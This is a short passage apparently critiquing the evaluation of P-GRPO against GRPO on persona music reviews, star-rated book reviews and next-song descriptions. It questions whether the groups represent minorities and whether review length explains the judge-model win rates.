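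The groups in these tasks provide little evidence about minorities. The music reviews came from seven invented personas, such as a 40-year-old mechanic who loves metal and dislikes pop, with 400 reviews each. Because the groups were the same size, the improvement there can't come from protecting a minority. For the book reviews, the "preference group" was the number of stars, which the prompt already stated. Two judge models preferred P-GRPO's book reviews to GRPO's in 67% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the judge and its instructions. Comparing the lengths of the two methods' reviews would be worthwhile, since length is one of the few things the added constant can affect.

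In the next-song task, Wang and colleagues grouped real users by their listening histories, which is closer to grouping people by taste. The judges preferred P-GRPO's descriptions in 50% to 56% of comparisons on this task.
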